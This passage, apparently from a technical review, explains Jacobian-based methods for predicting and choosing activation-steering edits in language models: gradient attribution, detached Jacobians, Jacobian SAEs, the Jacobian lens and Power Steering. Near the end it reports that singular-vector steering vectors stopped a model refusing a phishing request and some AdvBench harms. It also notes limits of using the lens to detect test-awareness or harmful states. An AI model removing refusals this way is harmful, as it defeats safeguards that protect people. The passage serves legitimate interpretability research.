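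The Jacobian product for one feature can be reused across edits. Multiplying it by the planned change in the feature's activation gives the prediction for an edit of any strength, and adding the scaled products for several features gives the prediction for a joint edit. Reusing products doesn't always save time. For a single block of the model, Li timed a version of the prediction that repeats the TopK selection and found that exact recomputation was still faster at the numbers of interventions tried.

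### Gradient attribution

Ablation subtracts zᵢdᵢ from h. Putting this edit into the first-order formula gives

F(h − zᵢdᵢ) − F(h) ≈ −zᵢ(g·dᵢ)

The quantity zᵢ(g·dᵢ) is the feature's gradient attribution. If it is positive, ablating the feature should lower F by that amount. Clamping the feature at a value a should change F by (a − zᵢ)(g·dᵢ). When the edit covers several token positions, the predicted change is the sum of the terms for each position, each calculated with that position's activation and gradient.

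The three toy features had activations of 1, 0 and 1, so their attributions are 4, 0 and 0.8. The second feature's attribution is zero because there is nothing to ablate, although steering with it would lower F by 2 per unit of strength. Ranking features by attribution therefore finds those that contribute on this prompt, but misses inactive ones that might steer the model strongly.

The SAE's gate causes fewer problems here than in the feature-to-feature matrix. The gate determines zᵢ, but the gradient runs only through the model's own layers after the edit, and the reconstruction error stays in place. Guo and colleagues point out that even a discontinuous encoder such as JumpReLU doesn't affect this gradient.

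To predict the average effect of ablating a feature, researchers should multiply its activation by the slope g·dᵢ on each prompt before averaging. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and a slope of 1 on one prompt, and an activation of 0 and a slope of −1 on another. Multiplying the average activation of 1 by the average slope of 0 predicts no effect. The attributions on the two prompts are 2 and 0, so ablating the feature should lower F by 1 on average. For steering at a fixed strength, the order doesn't matter because the edit is the same on every prompt.

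Guo and colleagues compared these predictions with their single-feature ablations. When an ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted its sign correctly in 91 to 97% of cases, whereas the linear fit to activations did worse than chance. In the "Turkish" example, one backward pass closely predicted the effects of both ablations. A correct sign doesn't guarantee an accurate size, but these results are good evidence that gradients predict the effects of interventions better than correlations do.

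### Holding attention and normalisation fixed

Some published Jacobians include only part of the full derivative. In an attention step, the model takes a weighted sum of vectors from different token positions. It computes both the vectors and the weights from the residual stream, so an edit can change both. Many nonlinear steps have this form, A(h)h, where A(h) is a matrix that depends on h. The full derivative has one part for the change in h and another for the change in A(h). Freezing A(h) at its value from the unedited run keeps only the first part.

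Freezing a step makes it linear, so the contributions of its inputs add up exactly to its output. However, the Jacobian then omits any effect that works through the frozen part. For example, a feature that fires when the model recognises a test might make later tokens attend to the phrase that revealed the test. A Jacobian with frozen attention would miss this effect, which could be the one of most interest.

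A Jacobian computed with normalisation frozen ignores how an edit changes the input's length. Suppose a layer divides its input by the input's length, so that (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Adding (0.6, 0.8) to the input gives (3.6, 4.8), which has length 6, and the output is still (0.6, 0.8). The ordinary Jacobian correctly predicts no change. The frozen version still divides by 5, so it predicts a change of (0.12, 0.16). For small edits at right angles to the input, both versions give the same prediction.

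Multiplying the frozen version by the whole input gives (3, 4)/5 = (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly the layer's output, whereas the ordinary Jacobian gives zero because rescaling the input doesn't change the output. A matrix can therefore reconstruct an output exactly and still predict the wrong response to an edit.

### Detached Jacobians

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) applies this kind of freezing to a whole model. The method freezes the divisor in each normalisation step, the attention weights, and the nonlinear factor in each MLP's activation function. For example, the activation function Swish multiplies x by sigmoid(x), and the method treats sigmoid(x) as a constant. The software command for this is "detach", so the result is called the detached Jacobian. Detaching changes only the derivatives, so the model's output stays the same.

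The result is one matrix J⁺ᵢ for each input token. Multiplying each token's starting vector xᵢ by its matrix and adding the products should give the model's final vector y:

y = J⁺₀x₀ + J⁺₁x₁ + … + J⁺ₖxₖ

The reconstruction had a relative error of about one in a million with 32-bit arithmetic and one in a thousand with 16-bit arithmetic. Golden's revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports errors below 10⁻¹³ in double precision for models in the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, up to Qwen 3 14B. The ordinary Jacobian did not come close to reconstructing the output.

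This accuracy is not very surprising, because if every step has the form A(x)x and no layer adds a constant, multiplying the frozen matrices together must reproduce the output, apart from rounding. The error falls with more precise arithmetic, which fits this explanation. A near-exact reconstruction shows that the method froze the right terms, but it isn't evidence that the model responds linearly to a change. Golden says the matrices hold only at the input they were computed for, and expects them to be extremely different even a short distance away. The revised title's "equivalent linear" is a better description than "locally linear", which suggests that the matrices also work for nearby inputs.

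The matrices can still help describe a single computation. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", their dominant output directions in the later layers of Qwen 3 14B correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "only", and the model predicts "only" as the next word. Golden also tried steering with them by applying a matrix computed from "The Golden Gate" to a new prompt and mixing the result into a middle layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. These pilot results are one example for each of three models, so they don't show how reliably the method steers.

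### Training SAEs for a sparse Jacobian

With ordinary SAEs, a feature may affect many later features a little, which makes its role hard to describe. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, try to reduce the number of connections during training. They train two TopK SAEs together, one on the input x of an MLP and one on its output y, and add a penalty on the Jacobian between their features:

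loss = error(x) + error(y) + (λ/k²) × sum of |Jᵢⱼ|

Each error term is the mean squared reconstruction error of one SAE. Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of output feature i with respect to input feature j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting λ to zero gives two ordinary SAEs. The Jacobian J has the same form as EJD, with the MLP's own Jacobian in the middle. J leaves out the path by which the residual stream bypasses the MLP.

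With about 32,000 features on each side, the full matrix would have around a billion entries per token. But only k features are active in each SAE. Output features that TopK has not selected have derivatives of zero. Farnik and colleagues make the derivatives for inactive inputs zero too by applying TopK again before decoding, which leaves the activations unchanged. At most k × k entries can then be nonzero, or 1,024 when k is 32. They also derived a formula that computes this small block with three matrix multiplications. In a test on Pythia-70m, a small open model, training the pair of SAEs took 72 minutes, about 9% longer than training two ordinary SAEs at 33 minutes each.

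The penalty makes entries small but not exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues count how many exceed a threshold such as 0.01. On the larger Pythia-410m, they found far fewer large entries than with ordinary SAEs. At λ = 0.5, replacing activations with their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions only slightly more than with ordinary SAEs. Larger values of λ made the reconstructions worse, almost entirely in the output SAE. Automatic scores for how well descriptions fit the features were about the same for both kinds of SAE.

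A small derivative shows only that a small change to an input feature has little effect. A larger change could still have an effect, so a sparse Jacobian need not mean that few features interact. To check this, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from input features, whose median activation was 2.5. In 97.7% of feature pairs, the size of the change in the output feature was close to the size of the Jacobian entry. This result is encouraging for a single MLP, but the sparsity penalty makes many entries nearly zero, so some of the agreement may come from pairs with almost no effect to predict. The Jacobians were also sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, which suggests that some of the sparsity reflects what a model has learned.

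In an outside test, *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller benefit. It removed the less important connections between features and measured how much a model's output distribution changed as fewer connections remained. On a four-layer toy model with 216,000 parameters, Jacobian SAEs scored 8.54% better overall than ordinary TopK SAEs. They were 24.5% and 9.6% better at the two middle layers but 14.1% worse at the last. They were also much worse at the first layer, although scores there were tiny and Fillingham and colleagues suspect that λ was poorly chosen.

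Normalisation also limits where the method can be used, because each number in its output depends on every number in its input, which greatly complicates the efficient formula. To include normalisation, Fillingham and colleagues replaced it with a function that acts on each number separately and fine-tuned the model. They still could not train Jacobian SAEs effectively across a whole transformer block, which also contains attention. A feature for recognising a test would probably affect the output through many such blocks, so for now researchers have to trace its effects with Jacobians between ordinary SAEs, whose connections may be much less sparse.

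## Which steering directions come from the Jacobian itself?

The Jacobian can supply steering directions without an SAE, as well as predict the effect of adding an SAE's decoder vector. One method finds the direction that makes the model more likely to write a chosen word. Another finds the directions that change a later layer the most, regardless of what the change means.

### The Jacobian lens

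Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the word-based method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens. A local Jacobian describes how one position in one prompt affects the final layer. The J-lens averages many of them:

J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(this layer, position t)

The average runs over the earlier position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. Each layer has one such matrix.

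To read an activation h, a researcher multiplies it by J, applies the model's final normalisation, and multiplies by the unembedding matrix, which turns a vector into logits. The result is a ranked list of tokens, mostly words. J stands in for the layers h has not yet passed through. The logit lens, an older method, applies the unembedding to h without J, which works well in the last layers but less reliably in earlier ones.

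The direction for a word follows from the same formula. Let u be the word's row in the unembedding matrix. Ignoring the normalisation, the word's score is

u · (Jh) = (Jᵀu) · h

where Jᵀ is the transpose of J, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. The word's direction is therefore v = Jᵀu, and its score is the dot product of h with v. Adding a vector d of length 1 to h changes the score by v · d, which is largest when d points along v. The vector that reads the word is thus also the best direction for promoting it, as far as the averaged linear approximation holds.

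The vector v is the gradient of the word's score, averaged over positions and prompts. On each prompt, a backward pass from the score computes this gradient, which equals the local Jacobian's transpose times u.

### Why average over prompts?

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the particular use of that concept in that prompt. Averaging across prompts is meant to keep the general part. In the toy residual stream, suppose the gradient for "spider" is (1, 2) on one prompt and (1, −2) on another. The average is (1, 0). Raising the first number promotes the word on both prompts, so its effect remains in the average, while the second number's effect cancels because raising it promotes the word on one prompt and suppresses it on the other.

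On any single prompt, the average direction is weaker than that prompt's own gradient. An edit of length 1 along (1, 0) raises the score by 1 on either prompt, while an edit of the same length along the prompt's own gradient raises it by √5, or about 2.24. Golden's detached Jacobians keep the prompt-specific part that averaging removes.

Gurnee and colleagues tried several variants of the J-lens, such as leaving out later positions, freezing attention and changing the number of prompts, and found the same qualitative results. They also compared it with the tuned lens, which trains a linear map at each layer to match the model's output. On prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to skip that step and show the final answer. Its training objective doesn't reward preserving intermediate steps.

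### Adding, removing and swapping words

Adding a word's direction works like ordinary steering, h′ = h + αv. In one experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and prefilled its answer with a claim to have detected one. They added the direction for "lightning" while the model read the user's message. The model wrote "lightning" only when it had to say what the thought was. Across 100 concepts, it named the injected one in most trials. This fits the idea of a disposition, since the direction affected the text only when the conversation called for it.

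Removing a word means subtracting the part of h that lies along v. One experiment tested what such directions do in general by removing the ten most active directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell to near zero when the band was widest. Scores for multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed.

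Swapping replaces one word with another and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Suppose "spider" has the direction (1, 0) and "ant" has (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is

(2.6, 0.8) = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8)

The coordinates are 2 for "spider" and 1 for "ant". Swapping them gives 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6). The score for "spider" falls from 2.6 to 2.2, and the score for "ant" rises from 2.2 to 2.6. Any part of h at right angles to both directions would not change.

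The coordinates differ from the scores because the directions overlap. The "ant" component contributes 0.6 of the original "spider" score of 2.6. Removing everything along the "spider" direction would leave (0, 0.8), which would also cut the "ant" score from 2.2 to 0.64. The swap separates the two components with a pseudoinverse, which finds the combination of the two directions that best matches h.

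### Swapping a step in the model's reasoning

The most informative swaps involve words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. After Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, the most likely answer became 6.

They repeated this on 50 such questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. A trial succeeded if the answer that fits the replacement became the most likely next token. The success rate was 54% in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

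One worry is that the "spider" direction may contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. Comparing swaps of the intermediate with swaps of the answer itself, at different depths, tests for this. The intermediate swap took effect about 17 percent earlier in the median case, as expected if the model first works out the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

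Another control asked whether any direction that represents the intermediate would do as well. For each one, they averaged the activations over prompts that imply it in different ways, then subtracted the average over all the intermediates. They split the resulting vector in two. One part was the closest match they could build from 25 J-lens directions, which accounted for only about 10 to 15% of its variance. The other part was everything left over. They then made the same swaps on 90 questions:

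| What was swapped | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|
| J-lens word directions | 60% |
| Part built from J-lens directions | 61% |
| Everything left over | 28% |
| Everything left over, with the concept's J-lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The small part produced most of the effect. Much of the remainder's effect also seems to have passed through J-lens directions in later layers, since holding those coordinates fixed nearly removed it. This is good evidence that the directions carry the intermediate step in these questions. However, the researchers had first checked that the intermediate step showed up in the J-lens, so the rates provide little evidence about steps that the lens can't identify.

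Success was lower in a broader test. They swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in prompts that asked for different facts about it, such as a country's capital, language and continent. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Failures were concentrated among concepts whose direction was only weakly present before the swap, and number words had the lowest success rate.

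A word can also appear in the readout without affecting the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read passages in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named and changed its choice of author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the text in fluent Spanish. Results were similar across eight passages. As with SAE features, the readout alone doesn't show that the model uses the word for a given task.

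Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) steered three open models with J-lens directions in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*. They took the word that most often ranked first in the readout just before the answer, over the last ten layers, and steered towards or away from it with increasing strength until the answer changed in meaning. For Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, changing the answer took an average edit of about 13% of the residual vector's length when the original answer was right and 4% when it was wrong.

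Correct answers needed larger edits on average in every model and dataset, but edit size predicted errors only modestly. Its AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer scores as more fragile than a random right one, ranged from about 56% to 75%, where guessing gives 50%. The edits are made late in the model, where a J-lens direction is close to the word's own unembedding vector, so their size may partly reflect how far the top answer's logit leads the others.

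### How do these directions compare with SAE features?

Unlike an SAE feature, a J-lens direction needs no trained dictionary and has a label from the start, because a word defines it. It also has a guaranteed connection to the model's output, at least on average and for small edits.

The drawback is that the J-lens describes only a small part of the activation. Like an SAE, the J-lens has more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so Gurnee and colleagues describe an activation as a sum of a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. It accounted for at most 10% of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations beyond what random directions could explain. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65%, though in a different model.

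A researcher can read an SAE feature with the lens by replacing h with the feature's decoder vector d, so that each word's score is v · d. In the toy example, the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", so the feature would read as "ant". Unlike the usual list of a feature's promoted tokens, this readout includes the average effect of the later layers.

Some decoder vectors give a readout in which a few tokens score far above the rest, while others raise thousands of tokens slightly. Gurnee and colleagues measured this difference with kurtosis, which is high when a few values stand out. Only a small fraction of features aligned well with the J-space, and the rest mostly concerned syntax and other low-level processing.

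They then sorted SAE decoder vectors into six groups by the kurtosis of their readouts and measured how strongly the next MLP amplified each group compared with random directions. In the middle layers, the MLP amplified J-lens directions about ten times as much as random ones. Among SAE features, it amplified the group with the most sharply peaked readouts most, and the bottom half stayed near the random level. In the earlier part of those layers, it amplified the top SAE group more than the J-lens directions.

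They take this last result as a sign that some SAE features lie closer than J-lens directions to the directions the model uses, because each J-lens direction has to match a single token. This suggests using the lens to choose which features to steer. But the measurement passes each direction through an MLP without the rest of the activation, and strong amplification there doesn't show that steering the direction would change the model's behaviour.

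### What the lens leaves out

Many concepts have no single-token name. For example, "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears separately as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. More diffuse concepts may not appear at all. Gurnee and colleagues have a way to derive directions for longer phrases but expect that others can improve it.

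In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. This could mean that the model has not yet computed anything expressible in words, or that the averaged Jacobian fails there. In the last few layers, the lens mainly shows the next token. The paper calls the middle band, from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, the workspace, after a theory of consciousness from neuroscience. Even there, some readouts make no sense to a human reader.

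The list of words also has no structure, so when "fake" appears while a model reads a safety test, the lens does not show what the model represents as fake or whether it has connected this to its own situation. Tasks such as continuing a Spanish passage can bypass the J-space. A harmful behaviour might too if the model has been trained on it enough, so a readout with no words related to a state is weak evidence that the state is absent.

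### A forecast of words soon to be said

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why an average of derivatives taken on unrelated prompts could be informative about a new activation, h. It treats the J-lens as a forecast of y, the average of the model's final-layer vectors from the current position onwards. One could predict y from h by fitting a linear function to many examples by least squares. By Stein's lemma, if h follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the slope of this fit equals the average Jacobian, so the J-lens is the best linear forecast of y.

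The average Jacobian can differ from the least-squares slope when h is not Gaussian. For example, if h is a single number and y = h³, the derivative is 3h². When h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both 3. But when h is 1 or −1 with equal probability, y equals h, so the least-squares slope is 1 while the average derivative is still 3. Using the average Jacobian to forecast y would then overstate it by a factor of three.

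Yan and colleagues estimated the errors from non-Gaussian activations and from nonlinearity in Qwen3-8B. Both errors were smaller in layers closer to the output, which is one possible explanation for the poor readouts in early layers.

A small share of position pairs accounted for most of the contribution to the average, measured by the squared size of each pair's Jacobian. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or to one just after it, so the forecast mostly concerns words the model is about to output. Others involved a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones.

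If the remaining pairs mostly add noise, leaving them out should improve the lens. Yan and colleagues built lenses from 200 text examples and counted how often a known intermediate concept appeared among the top ten words, over all layers and positions. Keeping only the strongest 20% of pairs raised the average count over six tasks from 18.7 to 22.1, but keeping only the strongest 1% lowered it to 16.5. They also tried to separate next-word prediction from intermediate concepts by removing the pairs that link a position to itself, but results for both got worse. The work covers one model, and they describe it as unfinished.

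### Directions that survive the averaging

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object to the Gaussian argument because transformer activations are far from Gaussian, with a few numbers that can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They ask instead which directions an average of Jacobians favours. For a direction d of length 1, the length of the averaged response splits exactly into three factors:

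length of Jd = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

Magnitude is the average length of the change that d causes in the final layer. Lag coherence is the share of that length that remains after averaging the change over later token positions, and it is low when the change keeps reversing from token to token. Context coherence is the share that then remains after averaging over prompts.

Suppose one direction changes the final activation by (3, 0) on one prompt and by (−3, 0) on another. Its magnitude is 3, but its context coherence is 0, so Jd is zero. Another direction changes the activation by (1, 0) on both prompts and scores 1. The lens ranks this weaker direction higher because its effect is consistent. The readout can therefore miss a strong feature whose effect depends on the context.

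None of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along d. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction favoured by averaging can explain an arbitrarily large or small share of the variance, which fits the finding that the J-space holds at most 10%. Lag coherence also fits an experiment in which Claude copied a sentence while thinking about citrus fruit. The lens showed "orange", which was unrelated to the copied words but matched the topic that stayed the same throughout.

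The theory was tested on small two-layer transformers that predicted sequences generated by three hidden variables. When the variables differed in how long they persisted, the lens ranked them in the predicted order in every training run. When they differed in lag coherence, the order was right in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other layer. Results for context coherence were noisier. These are toy models, so the tests support the mathematics more than they support any particular account of Claude.

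The two theories also highlight different effects. Yan and colleagues find that much of the average comes from a position's effect on itself, while Ostrow and colleagues emphasise effects that persist over many tokens. This difference may come partly from their definitions, because the formula that Ostrow and colleagues analyse starts at the next position and leaves out a position's effect on itself, which the original lens includes.

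### Directions with the largest effect

A researcher can look for the edit of length 1 that changes a later activation most, instead of starting from a word. This edit is the top right singular vector of the Jacobian, r₁, and the length of Jr₁ is the top singular value, σ₁. The next right singular vector is the direction that changes the activation most among those at right angles to r₁, and so on.

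For the local Jacobian [[2, 0], [1, −1]] from the earlier example, r₁ is about (0.97, −0.23). Steering along r₁ changes the later activation by 2.29 per unit of strength, compared with 1.22 for the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8). The direction −r₁ has the same singular value, so the singular value doesn't determine whether to steer along r₁ or −r₁.

Ostrow and colleagues show that each J-lens direction is a weighted sum of the averaged Jacobian's right singular vectors. Each singular vector's weight is its singular value times how well its effect on the final layer matches the unembedding vector of the J-lens direction's word. The J-lens thus mixes the strong directions into combinations that are each labelled with a word, whereas interpreting a singular vector requires steering with it and reading the result.

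Power iteration finds r₁ without computing the whole matrix. It starts with any vector, multiplies it by J and then by Jᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The part of the vector along r₁ grows fastest, so it soon dominates. Starting from (0.6, 0.8), three rounds give (1.00, 0.09), (0.98, −0.18) and (0.97, −0.22), the last of which is close to r₁. Multiplying by J takes a Jacobian-vector product, and multiplying by Jᵀ takes a backward pass. Running the method on several vectors at once, while keeping them at right angles to each other, finds the top few directions.

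Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, call this method Power Steering. It recovers the top vectors for one pair of layers in roughly 15 forward passes. They compared it with two other methods on Qwen3-14B.

One of these, contrastive activation addition (CAA), steers with a contrast vector, as in the SAE-TS comparison. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) computes this vector from pairs of opposed answers to the same question. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), which introduced the method, used it to shift multiple-choice answers for every behaviour tested and also tried it on free-form answers.

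The other method, MELBO, doesn't need such pairs. Like Power Steering, it looks for a vector at one layer that causes a large change at a later one, but it runs the full nonlinear model and adjusts the vector step by step, which takes much more compute.

Ayyub and Strand tested the methods on seven sets of questions that Anthropic wrote about risks from advanced AI. They scored each method by the difference between the logits of the answers' first tokens, and by having a language model judge sampled text. Power Steering and MELBO steered more strongly than CAA, and their vectors transferred better between question sets. Power Steering nearly matched MELBO on logits but did modestly worse on sampled text. On these questions, Power Steering's linear approximation therefore found directions nearly as useful as those from MELBO's nonlinear search, with a fraction of the computation.

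Comparisons with CAA can be unfair because CAA gives one vector per layer, while the other methods can give several and so have more chances to find a strong one. The fairest test would be to choose among those vectors using different questions from the ones used for evaluation. A large singular value guarantees only a large change in activations, which might be a change of format or style.

Mapping a pair of layers takes little compute, so Ayyub and Strand could map every pair in the model. Starting from a single request for a phishing email, they found vectors that stopped the model from refusing. These vectors also worked on some categories of harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard set of such prompts. Useful vectors were easiest to find on prompts where either of two responses was plausible, such as complying or refusing.

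## When does the Jacobian's prediction match what steering does?

A Jacobian gives the rate at which an output starts to change as steering begins. Steering strong enough to alter a model's behaviour can go well beyond the range where that rate holds. Suppose that steering at strength α changes some output, such as a logit difference, by

F(α) = 2α − 0.5α²

The derivative at zero is 2, so the first-order prediction is 2α:

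| Strength α | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.195 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 10 | −2.5 |
| −3 | −6 | −10.5 |

The slope at strength α is 2 − α, so it reaches zero at a strength of 2. Beyond that, stronger steering reduces the effect, and beyond 4 the output moves in the opposite direction from the prediction. The prediction's error is 0.5α², so doubling the strength quadruples it. More generally, if the slope changes by at most L per unit of strength, the error is at most Lα²/2.

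Normalisation is one reason the Jacobian's prediction can fail at large steering strengths. Suppose a layer divides its input by the input's length, and steering changes the activation from (1, 0) to (1, α). The second number of the output is then α/√(1 + α²), which has a slope of 1 at α = 0 but stays below 1. At α = 3, the Jacobian's prediction is 3, but the true value is about 0.95. Attention weights also cannot exceed 1, because they are positive and sum to 1.

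### How far the prediction holds

Guo and colleagues compared the effects predicted by gradients with the measured effects of steering at increasing strengths, using the same four models as in their ablation tests. In separate runs, they added and subtracted a feature's decoder vector at the last token of the prompt and measured the log-probability of the correct answer. At the smallest step, a quarter of the usual variation along the feature's direction among similar prompts, the median ratio of measured to predicted effect was 1.000 or 1.001 in every model. This agreement shows that the gradients were correct, but these edits typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

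They also took features selected by a statistical ranking and steered each one by multiples of its highest activation on the test prompts. At that maximum, the gradient predicted the correct sign for about 95 to 98% of feature and task pairs, depending on the model. The measured effect differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size in 4 to 24% of pairs. At five times the maximum, it differed by that much in 65 to 74% of pairs.

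Steering at the feature's recorded maximum changed the model's top answer token in 5 to 22% of trials, and steering at five times the maximum changed it in 30 to 68%. The derivative was therefore least reliable at the strengths that changed answers most often. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used ten times the recorded maximum, which is beyond the tested range.

Gradients also became less useful for choosing features as the edits grew larger. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether the feature with the largest gradient also had the largest measured effect per unit of steering. It did in all 28 when the edit was one standard deviation of the natural variation, in 16 when the edit was the maximum activation, and in 5 when it was five times the maximum. Choosing a feature at random would succeed in about 3.

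Even these figures may overstate how accurately the Jacobian predicts the effect of steering in one direction. The measured effect was the difference between the results of adding and subtracting the vector, divided by the distance between the two edits. For the example F at a strength of 3, this gives (1.5 + 10.5)/6 = 2, which equals the derivative at zero. The effect of curvature cancels in the subtraction, so the measured effect matches the derivative even though the derivative mispredicts each edit.

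Ablation avoids this problem because it moves the activation in only one direction. The gradient usually predicted the sign of an ablation's effect, as the earlier comparison showed, but it predicted the size less consistently. The average correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.60 and 0.57 in the two Gemma models.

Larger edits can increase the error here too. In the "Turkish" example, ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised the answer's standardised log-probability by 0.201, close to the predicted 0.224. Ablating a set of ten features chosen by gradient raised it by 0.381, below the predicted 0.479.

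### When features enter or leave the selection

Feature activations at a later layer can also jump when features enter or leave a TopK SAE's selection. The TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M that Li studied keep the 16 highest-scoring features out of 32,768 at each token. Suppose the 16th-highest score is 1.00 and an excluded feature scores 0.99. An edit that raises its score by 0.02 without changing the others raises its activation from 0 to 1.01, about fifty times the change in score. In a ReLU SAE, the same increase in score, from −0.01 to 0.01, raises the activation by only 0.01.

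Li found that scaling a feature to 0.9 of its activation changed the set of features selected in the next layer in 19 to 25% of cases, compared with the 74 to 89% reported earlier for zeroing it. Multiplying the feature by four changed the set in 95 to 99% of cases. When zeroing a feature changed the set, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73 to 84% of the total squared change in activations. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, zeroing a feature moved at least one later feature across zero in 69% of cases, but the features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the change.

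The standard prediction keeps the original selection of top features. Li compared it with a version that adds the predicted change to every score and then selects again. In the table, the error is the length of the difference between the predicted and true changes, divided by the length of the true change. A perfect prediction has an error of 0, and predicting no change gives an error of 1.

| SAEs | Feature scaled to | Median error, original selection | Median error, new selection |
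|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, Pythia-70M, layers 3 to 4 | 0 | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| | 0.5 | 0.702 | 0.042 |
| | 0.9 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| ReLU, Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 to 4 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.022 |
| | 0.5 | 0.027 | 0.011 |
| | 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Halving a feature's activation is an edit half as large as zeroing it, yet the standard prediction's error barely falls with the TopK SAEs. A smaller edit changes which features are selected less often, but the resulting jumps in activation are no smaller. A prediction that redoes the TopK selection after the edit would be exact if the layer responded linearly along the edit, so its remaining error comes from curvature in the model. For single-feature edits to this small model, changes in the selection caused most of the standard prediction's error.

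Steering changes the cutoff as well as the scores, so comparing each predicted score with the old cutoff is inaccurate. With errors pooled over the three scaling factors, the median error on the Pythia-70M pair was 0.516 using the old cutoff and 0.033 when the predicted scores were ranked again to select the active features.

### Does the model jump too?

An SAE's features can jump without a jump in the model's activation. When one feature replaces another at the cutoff, the decoder removes one vector and adds another, each about the size of the cutoff, however small the edit was. Li found that the decoded change from features turning on and off was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the whole change in the model's activation. The reconstruction error also changed, which cancelled the excess.

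In a test on subject–verb agreement, Li wrote the predicted features back into Pythia-70M, kept the reconstruction error from before the edit, and compared the resulting change in preference for the correct verb form with the true change. The average error was 0.146 logits with the original selection, 0.285 with the new selection, and 0.237 when predicting no change. The new selection described the later SAE better but predicted the model's output worse, because the patch left out the compensating change in the reconstruction error.

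This result comes from one task on one small model, but it suggests caution about claims that steering one feature "switched on" another. The second feature may have been just below the cutoff, so researchers should also report how far its score moved. Predictions across several layers should stay in the residual stream until the last layer. Across two layers, Li found an error of 0.053 for a single Jacobian-vector product and 0.884 for the standard prediction when it passed through an SAE in the middle.

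### Why a regression slope gives another answer

A regression of output on activation compares different prompts, whereas a derivative measures how the output changes when one activation changes and the prompt stays fixed. The confounding described earlier can make the two differ. In an example from Guo and colleagues, two numbers in the activation are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. Regressing the output on the first gives a slope of 1, but steering the first has no effect.

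The regression slope and the gradient also differ when the response is curved. Suppose a feature's activation h is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, and the output is h²/4. The regression slope is 0.5. Ablation sets h to 0, which changes it by −1 on average, so the regression predicts an average effect of −0.5. The gradient is 0 when h = 0 and 1 when h = 2, so it predicts effects of 0 and −2, which average −1.

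Ablation changes the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts, an average change of −0.5. The regression predicts this correctly because the edit moves the feature between two values that occur in the data and nothing else affects the output. The gradient extends the slope at h = 2 down to h = 0, although the curve flattens in between.

On real features, regression was much less accurate. For features picked by the statistical ranking, Guo and colleagues found that the gradient was typically 3 to 5% as large as the regression slope. Simulations suggested that sampling noise alone would give typical ratios of 7 to 23%, so noise doesn't explain the whole gap. For the features with the largest regression slopes, those slopes were about 130 to 400 times the measured effect of a small steering edit.

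The regression also had little relevant variation to learn from. As described earlier, nearly all of the steering vector, typically more than 99.9% of its length, lay outside the directions in which the prompts in a group differed. Eleven prompts, the most in any group, can differ along at most ten independent directions, and the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions at each token, so even a random direction would have about 99.8% of its length outside those ten. The high share therefore doesn't show that steering vectors are unlike anything in natural text. A gradient can measure the slope in a direction along which the prompts don't differ, but not how that slope changes once a large edit has moved the activation far from any natural prompt.

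### SHAP scores and measured effects

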